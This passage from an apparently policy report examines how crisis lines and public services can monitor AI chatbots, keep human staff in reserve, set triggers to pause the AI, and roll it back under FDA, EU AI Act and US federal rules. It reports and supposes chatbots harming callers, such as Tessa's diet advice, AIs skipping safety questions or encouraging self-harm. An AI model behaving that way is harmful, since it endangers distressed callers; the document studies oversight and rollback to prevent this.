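Some developers avoid much of this work by keeping their chatbots scripted. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a rule-based chatbot in everyday use in both countries. Gemma Sharp, who helped develop JEM, also co-wrote the 2023 critique of Tessa. A scripted chatbot gives clumsy answers to unexpected messages, but people can check every sentence in the script before launch.

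### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Under US law, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device must normally submit a new application to the FDA. Since December 2022, the law has let the agency approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists future changes and describes how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make a listed change without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

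FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for changes to AI software should contain. The manufacturer describes each change specifically, sets out how it will build, test and release it, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes separately and together. The manufacturer must not release a change that fails its test unless it can resolve the failure. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that, under the reissued version, a plan should also cover how the manufacturer will monitor the device and when it will reverse an update.

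The FDA gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer may retrain it to reduce false alarms if the plan allows it. If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer still can't advertise that ability without another application, because nobody has reviewed the tests for it.

The guidance also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a triage tool catches 90% of urgent callers and the allowed loss is 2 percentage points. Two updates that each lose 1.5 points would both pass a comparison with the previous version, but the second would fail a comparison with the original because the tool would then catch only 87%.

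Crisis lines could adopt this rule now, but the FDA probably wouldn't have caught the change to Tessa. The legal definition of a device includes products intended to prevent disease, so Tessa might have qualified. But the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) acknowledges that most mental health apps reach the public as wellness products that the agency hasn't reviewed. As of November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, but none for mental health.

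If Tessa had been an authorised device with such a plan, a switch from prewritten to generative replies would almost certainly have fallen outside it, and Cass would have needed new approval. The FDA also recommends telling users about updates, for example through a version history, and such a notice would have given NEDA a chance to object. If Cass had gone ahead without approval, the FDA could have taken legal action, though perhaps only after someone noticed the change.

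A plan might not have covered the text about snacks. These plans cover changes significant enough to need a new application, and a few added sentences might not qualify. If the text was in the script from the start, there would have been no change to cover. A plan also would not have stopped NEDA from closing its helpline. The FDA's rules would have applied to Cass's software, and the closure changed what people needed from Tessa without changing the code.

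### When another company owns the model

Most suppliers of AI chatbots now build on someone else's general-purpose model. The crisis line has a contract with the supplier, which has its own contract with the model's developer. If the developer changes the model, the supplier may learn about it late or not at all, and the crisis line may learn even later. The source of a fault can also be hard to find, as it was with the blank replies in the DistressBench tests.

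The FDA faces the same problem. In its briefing for the November 2025 meeting, the agency noted that the underlying models may not be medical devices themselves and are meant to change rapidly. According to the law firm Venable (2025), the central regulatory challenge is evaluating devices that change with their models. Mondaq reports that FDA speakers at the meeting proposed combining predetermined change control plans with performance monitoring plans. Several advisers also thought that telling users which model a device is built on could help.

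A change control plan works best when the manufacturer can test a new version, reject it and keep the old one. A supplier that rents its model from a developer can do this only while the developer keeps the old version running. Once the developer retires that version, the supplier has to accept the update or switch off the service.

A crisis line should therefore ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model with a known retirement date, and check that the developer has promised this to the supplier. The four-stage plan for the invented line took 221 days. If the line started the plan with a model one year from retirement, it could use the model for only 144 days after the last stage, and would need to spend much of that time testing the replacement.

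The supplier can also keep a second model from another developer tested and ready, but this roughly doubles the testing, and the two models may respond differently to the same caller. Alternatively, the supplier can download a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run the model on its own computers. Nobody else can then change or retire that copy, but the supplier has to maintain it and fix its faults, and it may be less capable than the best rented models.

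The AI's behaviour can change even when the model version is fixed, because a developer may alter a filter around the model or the way it handles long conversations. To check for changes, the service can run the same few hundred test cases every night. It should compare failure rates instead of exact wording, since a generative model's replies vary anyway. If the AI usually skips a required safety question in 3 of 300 cases and one night skips it in 15, the service should investigate before the next shift, even if the supplier says nothing has changed.

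## Keeping enough human staff to take the work back

A crisis line can switch off its AI within minutes if the nightly test cases show that the AI has begun to skip safety questions. The line then needs enough human staff to answer the calls, but this fallback capacity tends to shrink once the AI is in use unless the line pays to maintain it.

### How a line loses its counsellors

A crisis line can lose most of its counsellors without laying anyone off. Suppose it has 48 when it introduces the AI and 30% of them leave each year, about the rate at which Texas lost benefits staff in the year of its pilot. If managers stop hiring because the AI is handling the work, about 34 counsellors will remain after one year, 24 after two and 16 after three.

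Turnover on crisis lines can be high even without AI. South Korea's health ministry blamed the demanding work for frequent departures from its suicide hotline, according to Asia Business Daily's *Suicide Prevention Hotline Calls Peak at Night, Counselors Reduced by Half* (2020). Hankyoreh's *Emotional labor behind suicide hotline* (2021) described the counsellors as overworked and paid the minimum wage. In April 2026, all 102 counsellors on the 109 line, which replaced that hotline, were on open-ended contracts, which in South Korea usually bring worse pay and prospects than regular employment. In 구's *자살예방 ‘109’ 상담사 전원 무기계약직* (2026), counsellors said they needed more job security to build up expertise. Announcing that AI will take over the work gives people in such jobs another reason to leave.

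Supervisors are fewer and harder to replace. A 988 centre must have one reachable at all hours, which takes four or five people, so losing two or three could put it in breach even if it still had plenty of counsellors. Volunteers may be the hardest to get back, because a helpline can't offer them a retention bonus. After NEDA asked its helpline volunteers to stop giving one-to-one support, it had no contract that let it recall them.

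### How long a rollback takes on an invented line

In the invented example of a line with 200 contacts a day, each contact takes 45 minutes, including the notes. A counsellor can spend about five hours of a shift on contacts. To allow for days off, holidays and illness, the line must employ 1.6 people for each daily shift, a ratio called the *cover factor*.

- 200 contacts × 0.75 hours = 150 hours a day
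- 150 hours / 5 hours = 30 shifts a day
- 30 shifts × 1.6 = 48 counsellors

If the AI takes 60% of contacts, 80 a day remain. Handling them takes 60 hours a day, which fills 12 shifts and requires a staff of about 19 counsellors. If the line cuts its staff to 19 and then has to switch off the AI, it will have 29 posts to fill.

Suppose the service can start training ten recruits immediately and ten more at the beginning of each following month. Training takes three months, so the first group is ready after three months, the second after four and the third after five. On these figures, each counsellor employed adds capacity for a little over four contacts a day.

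| Time since the rollback | Trained counsellors | Contacts they can take per day | Contacts unanswered per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | 19 | 79 | 121 |
| Fourth month | 29 | 121 | 79 |
| Fifth month | 39 | 163 | 37 |
| After five months | 49 | 204 | 0 |

About 14,400 contacts would go unanswered in those five months. Overtime wouldn't help much, since all 19 counsellors working 20% more would answer only 16 more contacts a day.

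A real line would probably take longer. In the third month it would have 30 trainees and only 19 experienced counsellors. If each trainer can look after six trainees, five of the 19 have to leave the phones, and the line can take only 58 contacts a day. If two in ten recruits drop out and one experienced counsellor leaves each month, closing the gap takes seven months instead of five.

The example also assumes that suitable people apply. US centres had trouble finding them before 988 opened, according to Louisville Public Media's *Call centers struggle to hire for nation's new mental health crisis line* (2022). The invented line is roughly the size of the average US centre. KFF Health News' *988-Hotline Counselors Air Concerns* puts the network at 10,000 to 11,000 counsellors in more than 200 centres, or about 50 each.

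### How fast real services added staff

South Korea's 109 line shows that five months may be optimistic. Asia Business Daily reported that recruitment to expand the line from 103 to 200 counsellors began on 28 May 2026, and that the new counsellors were to finish training in stages and be at work by October.

The line missed that target. On 16 November President Lee Jae-myung wrote that the increase was still under way, according to *李대통령 “109 자살 상담전화 증원 서두르겠다... 조금만 더 견뎌 달라* (이, 2026). He didn't say how many of the 97 new counsellors had started, so the shortfall could have been large or small. At a parliamentary audit on 20 October, a lawmaker said the line had answered 47.3% of calls, according to *자살예방 재점검 시급…지방은 '벼랑 끝'* (NewsTomato, 2026). That is no better than the 48% answered in the first quarter, but the lawmaker's figure had no stated period and may mostly cover months before any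 recruits arrived.

The government also arranged some help for the months in between. From June, callers on hold were to be offered a transfer to Lifeline, a South Korean charity with its own counsellors, and from July a rapid response team was to check whether people in the queue were in urgent danger. In July the government sent nine volunteers from a Seoul community organisation to the line for a month, according to Edaily's *자살예방상담전화 상담 공백 메운다…새마을회 자원봉사자 긴급 투입* (2026). If each volunteer had handled as many calls as a regular counsellor, the nine could have taken about 50 of the roughly 586 calls the line had been leaving unanswered each day.

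The 109 line had the president's attention, and its experienced counsellors slightly outnumbered its recruits. A line in the middle of a rollback would lack both advantages. The invented line would have three recruits for every two experienced counsellors.

SSA, the US benefits agency, found extra staff much faster. Its phone staff had fallen from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 between October 2024 and June 2025. In July it began assigning field-office employees to the phones, which made about 1,000 more people available each day, according to its Office of the Inspector General. SSA could do this because these employees already knew the benefits rules and it was moving its 1,231 field offices onto the same phone platform as the national line.

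The transfer left field offices with less staff time, because employees don't serve visitors or do their other work on days when they answer the national line. Nobody has independently measured the effect on the offices. SSA's managers said they had seen no major problems there, but the auditors didn't check. Hurried training can also go wrong, as it did with SSA's guidance on suicidal callers.

Few crisis lines can borrow a thousand staff from elsewhere in their organisation. The nearest equivalents are former counsellors, staff at local mental health clinics and counsellors on other lines. They could start within days if the line had already given them logins, checked their backgrounds and taught them its procedures. If the line leaves this until the AI fails, they will have to wait their turn for training.

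### Why some reversals were cheap

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), made the easiest reversal of the cases here. On 19 March 2024 it announced that its helpline for self-assessment tax returns would close from 8 April to 30 September and that callers would have to use online services instead. It halted this plan and changes to two other helplines the next day (HMRC, 2024). The lines were still open and their staff were still in place, so the reversal did little harm beyond damaging HMRC's credibility.

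The 20 days between the announcement and the closure gave critics time to raise well-founded objections. HMRC had sensibly started with a trial closure of the helpline in the summer of 2023, but it then went ahead without a clear result. During the trial, 68% of the people who used its digital assistant asked for a live chat, according to the accountancy firm Dunkleys. The Chartered Institute of Taxation pointed out that HMRC's own evaluation had found it too early to say whether callers had moved online for good. LITRG (2024), a group that campaigns for taxpayers on low incomes, complained that HMRC had shown no evidence for its claim that about two thirds of callers could deal with their query online.

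Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, went further before reversing its decision. In late July 2025 it told 45 customer service workers that their jobs were no longer needed, saying that a voice bot that triages incoming calls had cut call volumes by 2,000 a week. But according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, union members said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls.

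Both accounts could be true, since the bot might have handled 2,000 calls a week while overall demand rose by more than that. The union says managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months. Overtime is also evidence a manager can check quickly, and it doesn't depend on what counts as a call in the bot's log.

But the bank's figure looks too small to justify the cuts even if it was right. If each worker spends 25 hours a week talking to customers, 45 workers provide 1,125 hours. Spread over 2,000 calls, that is about 34 minutes a call, which seems long for a bank enquiry. At ten minutes a call, the bot would have saved the work of about 13 people. The bank may have had other reasons to expect savings, such as shorter calls after the bot's triage, but it hasn't published them.

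The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts. The bank told Digital Nation that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move to another role or take a payment to leave.

The bank could reverse the cuts fairly easily because only about three weeks had passed and it still had nearly all its staff. The 45 jobs were less than 2% of its contact-centre workforce, which Information Age puts at 2,400. But it still lost the experience of Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years, had helped test the chatbot's answers and chose not to return, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. People who have tested an AI know its faults well, so a crisis line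 should be especially reluctant to lose them.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI was doing the work of about 700 customer service agents. It partly reversed course in 2025, when its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it would hire more human agents but keep the AI. ITPro describes a plan in which customers could use the AI for basic support or choose a premium service with human staff.

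The figure of 700 is an estimate of workload, so we can't use it to work out how many trained people Klarna lost or would need to get back. Klarna could also hire at its own pace because its AI kept answering customers. A crisis line that has switched off its AI for encouraging self-harm can't do that. It also couldn't reasonably reserve human counsellors for callers who pay extra.

Klarna's experience doesn't seem unusual. ITPro reports that 55% of the UK technology leaders who had cut staff in favour of AI said they had acted too hastily and were short of skilled people. Such surveys reveal little about how much the mistakes cost.

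How hard it is to return work to human staff seems to depend mainly on what the organisation has already dismantled. HMRC only had to withdraw an announcement and the bank its redundancy notices, but Klarna had to recruit. The size of the cut also matters, because a service that keeps 40% of its staff can't cover a mistake with overtime the way one that keeps 98% can.

### Lost practice

Counsellors who stay may also get worse at the parts of the job that the AI does for them. There is little direct evidence of this from crisis lines. Many counsellors in the Indian copilot study worried about losing their skills, but nobody tested whether they had.

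Medicine has better data. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

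The drop of 6 percentage points is large, and it came quickly in doctors who had each done thousands of examinations. But the study wasn't randomised. The centres did many more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired, and the patients examined without AI may have differed from those in the first period.

Spotting growths on a screen also differs from talking to someone in despair. The closest parallel on a crisis line is a copilot that flags signs of suicide risk, because counsellors might stop looking for the signs themselves. A line could test this by switching off the copilot for one shift a week and checking whether counsellors miss more of the required safety questions than they did before the line adopted it.

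If a chatbot handles all the simpler conversations from start to finish, the remaining counsellors get as much practice as before, but only on the hardest ones. This is probably more exhausting for them, and recruits would have no easier conversations to learn on.

### Paying for a reserve

The simplest remedy is to keep more counsellors than the line needs while the AI is working. On the invented line, every ten extra counsellors shorten the recovery by about a month.

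| Counsellors kept | Extra posts | Time to full staffing after a rollback | Contacts unanswered in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 5 months | 14,400 |
| 29 | 10 | 4 months | 8,250 |
| 39 | 20 | 3 months | 3,400 |
| 48 | 29 | None | 0 |

A crisis line can delay layoffs and keep all 48 counsellors until the AI has proved reliable. Keeping the 29 extra posts for a year costs 348 months of pay, and it protects callers only from faults that appear within that year. With 30% turnover, the line may not need layoffs. It could let staff numbers fall as people leave, then start hiring again at a preset minimum, such as 29 counsellors.

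The line can reserve a random share of contacts, including easy ones, for human counsellors. This keeps counsellors in practice across the whole range of work, gives recruits contacts to learn on, and provides a comparison group for the contacts the AI handles. However, some callers will wait for a person when the AI could have answered them immediately. The reserved share also preserves skill more than staff numbers, so a line with 19 well-practised counsellors would still be 29 short of the number it needs to take the work back.

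A drill shows whether the fallback plan works. Running the invented line for a day without AI would take 30 shifts instead of 12. All 19 counsellors together could take only about 127 of the 200 contacts, which managers can calculate without a drill. With a reserve, each quarterly drill would need 18 extra shifts. The extra staff must be at their desks before anyone switches off the AI, because real callers shouldn't wait longer for an exercise. Reserve counsellors can also practise on simulated callers, as Nashville's 9-1-1 trainees do.

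**Mutual aid.** Crisis lines can agree to take each other's overflow, as Lifeline agreed to do for 109. If ten neighbouring lines of the same size shared the invented line's 121 unanswered contacts, each would get about 12 more a day, or 6% of its usual load. This takes little to maintain in quiet times, but the lines have to agree in advance on risk assessments, records and who may send emergency services. Helpers at another line will know less about clinics near the caller. The arrangement also fails if the neighbours rent the same AI, since a fault in the model could force all of them to switch it off on the same night, so each agreement should list which model each line uses.

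A natural objection is that a line paying for both the AI and 48 counsellors saves nothing, and could have spent the reserve's money on answering more people. Another is that staff with nothing to do will get bored and leave anyway.

The objection is weakest where a crisis line can't answer all its calls. If the AI takes only overflow calls, every counsellor stays busy and the line needs no separate reserve, as long as it keeps recruiting to replace those who leave.

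Reserve staff would also have plenty of work reviewing the AI's transcripts. On the invented line the AI handles 120 contacts a day. Reading every transcript at 15 minutes each takes 30 hours, which fills six shifts a day and requires about ten counsellors. The first ten extra posts in the table could therefore cover a complete review of the AI's work, which a careful operator would want in any case. Those ten would need to swap regularly with colleagues on the phones, because reading a transcript is no substitute for talking to a distressed person.

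The objection holds for the full reserve of 29, and a line that introduced AI to save money may not be able to afford even ten. Such a line can instead give the AI less of the work. If it can train ten recruits in three months, it needs to keep at least 38 counsellors to be fully staffed again three months after a rollback. Those 38 can take about 158 contacts a day, which leaves 42 contacts, or about a fifth, for the AI.

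## Deciding on a rollback and carrying it out

A crisis line that has kept enough counsellors can take its work back from the AI. A rollback begins with a trigger, such as a harmful reply or a failed test. Someone then decides how far to go, and staff restrict the AI or switch it off. The service then tells callers and tries to repair any harm. Switching off the AI may take only seconds, but deciding to do it can take far longer. In Indiana, people in the automated counties stayed on a failing system for about 11 months after officials had stopped expanding it.

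### What each day of delay costs

Once a service has detected a fault, it can estimate the cost of waiting:

harmful replies after detection = harmful replies per contact × contacts per day × days to decide and switch

If the AI gives a harmful reply in 1 of 200 contacts, handles 200 contacts a day and keeps running for 7 days after the problem is detected, it will give on average 7 more harmful replies (1/200 × 200 × 7), in addition to those before detection. In a small first stage with 10 contacts a day, the average for the same week is 0.35, which means about a 30% chance of at least one.

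The person making the decision won't know the true failure rate. Suppose reviewers have found one harmful reply in 300 transcripts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54, so another week at 200 contacts a day could mean anything from 0.1 to 26 more harmful replies. The service doesn't have to leave the AI running to get a better estimate, because reviewers can read old transcripts while it is off.

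### Triggers fixed in advance

A service can write down beforehand which events will pause the AI, or it can judge each case as it comes. The main argument for fixed triggers is speed, since nobody has to call a meeting. Another is that people set them before they know whose project will suffer.

A trigger that is too sensitive will often go off when nothing is wrong, and one that is not sensitive enough will miss real faults. In the nightly test, for example, the AI usually skips a required safety question in 3 of 300 cases, but the count will vary by chance even if nothing has changed.

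| Skipped questions that set off the alarm | False alarms | Average time to notice that the rate has doubled | Chance of noticing a fivefold increase on the first night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | About 4 a year | 4 nights | 98% |
| 15 or more | Almost none | About 2 years | About half |

The service could use both thresholds. At eight skipped questions, a supervisor would investigate before the next shift and send high-risk callers to counsellors in the meantime. At fifteen, the service would pause the AI.

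A fixed trigger can also measure the wrong thing. Under Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, a trigger based on the number of debts withdrawn would have missed the problem, because the department was withdrawing fewer debts while the whole method was unlawful. Nobody can list every failure in advance either, so a counsellor who takes over from the AI and hears that it told a caller to stop taking their medication should be able to call for a rollback without checking whether the plan mentions medication.

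I think a fixed trigger should pause or restrict the AI, and only the clinical lead should be able to override it, by signing a written reason. Any shift supervisor should also be able to pause the AI on their own judgement. Restarting should be harder than pausing, because a supervisor who pauses the AI by mistake can correct that within hours.

### When switching off does more harm

This rule is harder to accept because pausing the AI could harm people who rely on it when nobody else can answer.

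The invented line receives 200 contacts a day, of which the AI takes 120. It has 29 counsellors, including ten who normally review transcripts. If the line switches off the AI and puts all 29 on the phones, they can take about 121 contacts a day, leaving 79 unanswered. If 2% of callers are at imminent risk, that includes one or two of the 79. At a failure rate of 1 in 200, the AI would have given 0.6 harmful replies a day.

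So the pause leaves about 130 contacts unanswered for each harmful reply it prevents. If there is an even chance that the alarm is false, the expected number doubles to about 260. Whether the pause is justified depends on the harm. It clearly isn't if the AI has been giving out an old phone number for a clinic. If the AI has encouraged someone to kill themselves, the line should still pause it, because the true failure rate could be many times higher than 1 in 200 and the next few hours could be much worse than average.

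A false alarm does much less harm if other lines can help. Ten neighbouring lines could take about eight of the 79 contacts each, and callers would then face little more than a longer wait and a counsellor who knows less about local clinics. A line with good fallback capacity can therefore use sensitive triggers, while a line without it will be under pressure to set them so high that they never go off.

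### Four degrees of rollback

A service doesn't have to choose between leaving the AI alone and stopping it.

| Degree | When it may be enough | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one feature | The fault clearly comes from that feature, such as generative answers in a scripted chatbot | The same fault may exist elsewhere in the system |
| Restore an earlier version | The fault appeared after a known update | The developer may have retired the old version, or it may have the same fault |
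| Send high-risk contacts to humans | The AI handles ordinary conversations well but fails people in danger | Someone has to identify those people without relying on the faulty AI |
| Stop the AI | The AI encourages harm, or nobody knows the cause | Callers may get no answer |

Sending high-risk contacts to humans can prevent most of the AI's harmful replies. Suppose one caller in five on the invented line is at high risk, and these callers receive four in five of the harmful replies. A fixed form asks every caller the two safety questions, and anyone who answers yes goes straight to a counsellor. If the form identifies nine in ten high-risk callers, counsellors can take the 36 it identifies and 85 other callers, leaving 79 for the AI. Every caller still gets an answer, and the expected number of harmful replies in a week falls from about four to one.

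But that depends on people answering the form honestly, and some won't. It would also be the wrong response to an AI that brings up suicide with callers who hadn't mentioned it. When the cause is unknown, it is safer to stop the AI first and then restore it in steps as the cause becomes clearer. Starting with the mildest measure and escalating after each failure would test each measure on callers.

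### Switching over and telling callers

People will be in the middle of conversations when the supervisor pauses the AI. At 120 conversations a day, an average of about four people will be talking to it at any moment if each conversation lasts 45 minutes, with more in the evening. Both cutting them off and letting the AI continue could be dangerous.

The service should send new contacts to human counsellors immediately, and counsellors should join the conversations already under way, starting with anyone who has mentioned suicide. If no counsellor is free, the caller should get a short message that a person wrote in advance. It should say that a counsellor will take over, roughly how long the wait will be, and how to reach emergency services now. The counsellor needs the transcript so that the caller doesn't have to start again, but should repeat the safety questions in case the AI misunderstood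 the answers.

Some callers will have chosen the AI because they didn't want to talk to a person. Moving them to a voice call may make them leave, so the service should offer text chat with a counsellor where it can.

The service should promptly publish an account of the fault, with the dates affected and what people should do if they used the AI then. It doesn't need to explain the fault to a caller in distress. Describing the fault as "maintenance" would make it harder for callers to realise that they received bad advice.

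### Why organisations wait

Managers often have reasons to keep a failing system running that have little to do with callers.

The people deciding on a rollback may have already spent the savings expected from replacing staff, as Texas did by cutting funding for staff before its pilot opened. Texas still suspended the pilot quickly, so budgeting this way doesn't rule out a quick stop. A crisis line can avoid the problem by leaving the savings out of its budget until the AI has passed its last stage gate.

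Contracts can also delay a rollback. Indiana spent nine months on a corrective plan with IBM before ending a ten-year agreement. A contract should let the service suspend the AI immediately, without proving a breach, and settle what is owed later.

Abandoning a policy in public is also embarrassing, which may help explain why Australian officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt. But HMRC withdrew its helpline closure within a day, so embarrassment doesn't always prevent a reversal.

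Organisations also treat warnings as isolated mistakes, as NEDA and Cass did with the first complaint about Tessa. This is easy to do because the first report of a widespread fault looks just like a report of a rare one. The service should search for similar replies before anyone calls a report isolated.

Finally, there may be nobody with both the knowledge and the authority to act. With Tessa, the researchers knew what the chatbot was supposed to say, Cass controlled the software, and NEDA could take the chatbot off its website. A crisis line needs one named person on every shift who can pause the AI without asking anyone.

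These explanations come from cases where we know the outcome, and hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Organisations also receive false alarms, which rarely lead to an inquiry.

### Who can compel a stop

If managers won't roll the system back, someone outside the service may have to force them to. A funder can withhold money, a court can issue an order, and a supplier can cut off access. Some regulators can order a system off the market, though for crisis services these powers are newer and narrower than one might expect.

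The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. The list, in *Annex III* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits. It also includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, or triages emergency patients.

That wording leaves it unclear whether a suicide hotline is an emergency service. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, classes a chatbot as high-risk if it triages contacts with emergency mental health services. The same applies to software that listens to emergency calls and helps the call-taker judge their severity, even though a human makes the decision. Software that only transcribes calls is not high-risk. By analogy, a copilot that flags suicide risk for an emergency service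 is probably high-risk, and one that only writes up notes probably isn't. A charity that runs a listening line could argue that the line isn't an emergency service.

The Commission published draft guidelines on these questions in May 2026. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, point out that the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators.

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system its "deployer". *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires the deployer of a high-risk system to monitor it and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and tell the supplier and the national authority without undue delay. It must also report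 a serious incident immediately.

This is a low threshold, since the deployer needs only a reason to think there may be a risk. The article also makes no exception for a service that has nobody else to answer the phones, so a crisis line in that position could be legally required to leave callers without an answer.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The rules will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to a timeline that the European Parliament updated in October 2026 in its *AI Act* (2025).

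Even then, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, the rules will cover a high-risk system already in use before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes. A charity that launches a triage chatbot in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, and would have a reason to avoid redesigning it.

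National authorities can also order an operator to stop using a system. *Article 79*, in the European Commission's version, lets them investigate a system that may present a risk. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authorities must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator doesn't, they must take provisional measures, such as banning or restricting the system.

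This procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. But an authority has to find a breach, and the high-risk rules that a triage system might break aren't in force. For now, the authority would mostly have to rely on the Act's list of banned practices or its transparency rules.

The procedure is also slow for a crisis line. Fifteen working days is three weeks, so a system that sends one harmful reply a day would send 21 more in that time, in addition to those it sends during the investigation. The European Commission expects complaints from individuals to be essential to enforcement, but on a crisis line the first complaint may come long after the first harmful reply.

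In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memo that sets rules for "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees it. The agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and give people affected by its decisions a timely human review. If the system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must "safely discontinue" it.

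An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year. For a service that people rely on, this works better than the EU's duty to suspend, but it also gives an agency a way to keep a poor system running. Small, temporary pilots have to follow the minimum practices only where practicable.

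The deadline for compliance was 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* and reports that some had met the requirements, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the Veterans Crisis Line. Others had reclassified some uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Reclassifying a use may be correct, but it also exempts that use from the requirements.

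The memo binds federal agencies, so it doesn't directly cover the independent centres in the 988 network or a charity's chatbot. It also excludes software that follows only rules written by humans. If an American agency had used income averaging as Robodebt did, the memo would not have covered it, and the EU's definition of AI would probably exclude a similar system too. Some of the most harmful automation in benefits work would therefore fall outside rules written partly with such harms in mind.

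A court or tribunal can hold an organisation liable for what its chatbot tells people. In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada's chatbot had told him that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after booking, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

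The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the loss was simple to prove because Moffatt could show the price of the tickets. Relatives of someone who died after talking to a crisis chatbot would have to show that the chatbot's reply contributed to the death, which is much harder. Still, a crisis line would be unwise to assume that it can blame the software. Liability also comes too late to prevent the harm, and fear of it may discourage a service from telling people that it harmed them. The service should get legal advice in advance on how to tell them.

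### Finding and helping the people affected

Repair starts with working out when the fault began, which is usually before anyone noticed it. If every transcript carries a version number, staff can start from the update that introduced the fault. Otherwise they should go back to the last date the AI clearly passed its tests.

Suppose the fault on the invented line began ten days before the pause. The AI had 1,200 conversations in that time. At a rate of 1 in 200, about six of those contain a harmful reply. Reading all 1,200 at 15 minutes each would take 300 hours. The ten counsellors who normally review transcripts are now on the phones, replacing the AI, so a rollback plan that relies on them for both jobs will fail at one of them.

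The line can use a flagger, built on a different model from the faulty chatbot, to decide which conversations to read first. A flagger with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would mark about 65 of the 1,200 conversations, probably including five or six of the harmful ones. One person could read those 65 in about 16 hours. Supervisors from other lines or retired counsellors could read them on the first day and then work through the rest.

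A benefits agency should reopen every case that the faulty system decided, without waiting for people to appeal, and should stop collecting any debts in the meantime. In Michigan and Australia, many people were wronged by such systems before they managed to prove it. A crisis line should similarly correct its own records, because if the AI wrongly rated someone as low risk, that rating could mislead the next counsellor who talks to them.

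A counsellor should then call those who received a harmful reply, beginning with anyone who seemed to be in danger. The counsellor explains that the advice was wrong, asks the safety questions again and offers a follow-up. A voicemail shouldn't mention suicide or the name of the service, because someone the person lives with may not know they called, or may be the person they called about. A harmful reply ten days ago isn't by itself evidence of imminent risk today, so it doesn't justify sending the police.

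Many people will be impossible to reach. If half the callers leave a number and agree to a follow-up, the line can call about three of the six. It may have coded versions of the other numbers, which let it recognise repeat callers but not ring them back. It can attach a note to each code so that a counsellor who takes the person's next call knows what happened. For the rest, the line can only publish a notice with the dates, which many won't see.

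I don't think the line should collect every caller's details so that it can repair its mistakes. Some people call only because they can stay anonymous, and losing them could do more harm than an occasional failure to trace someone. Asking a phone company to identify a caller afterwards would also break the promise of anonymity, and is hard to justify unless that person's life is in immediate danger. The line could instead ask callers an optional question: "If we find out later that we gave you bad advice, may we contact you?"

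A similar conflict arises over how long to keep transcripts. A line that deletes them after a week protects its callers' privacy but can't find out whom it harmed in the other three days of the example. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. That period seems reasonable for a crisis line too, if few people can read the transcripts and the line tells callers how long it keeps them.

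### A rollback plan for the invented line

The plan below should fit on one printed page, with names and phone numbers in place of job titles. It assumes the staffing in the earlier example, in which the AI takes 120 of 200 daily contacts, the line employs 29 counsellors, and ten neighbouring lines have agreed to help. If the supervisor pauses the AI within 15 minutes of a trigger, a fault that affects 1 in 200 contacts will produce about 0.006 further harmful replies in new conversations, compared with 4.2 if the decision takes a week.

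| When | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a restriction | The nightly test finds 8 to 14 skipped safety questions, or a valid complaint reveals a lesser error. High-risk callers go to counsellors while someone investigates | Shift supervisor |
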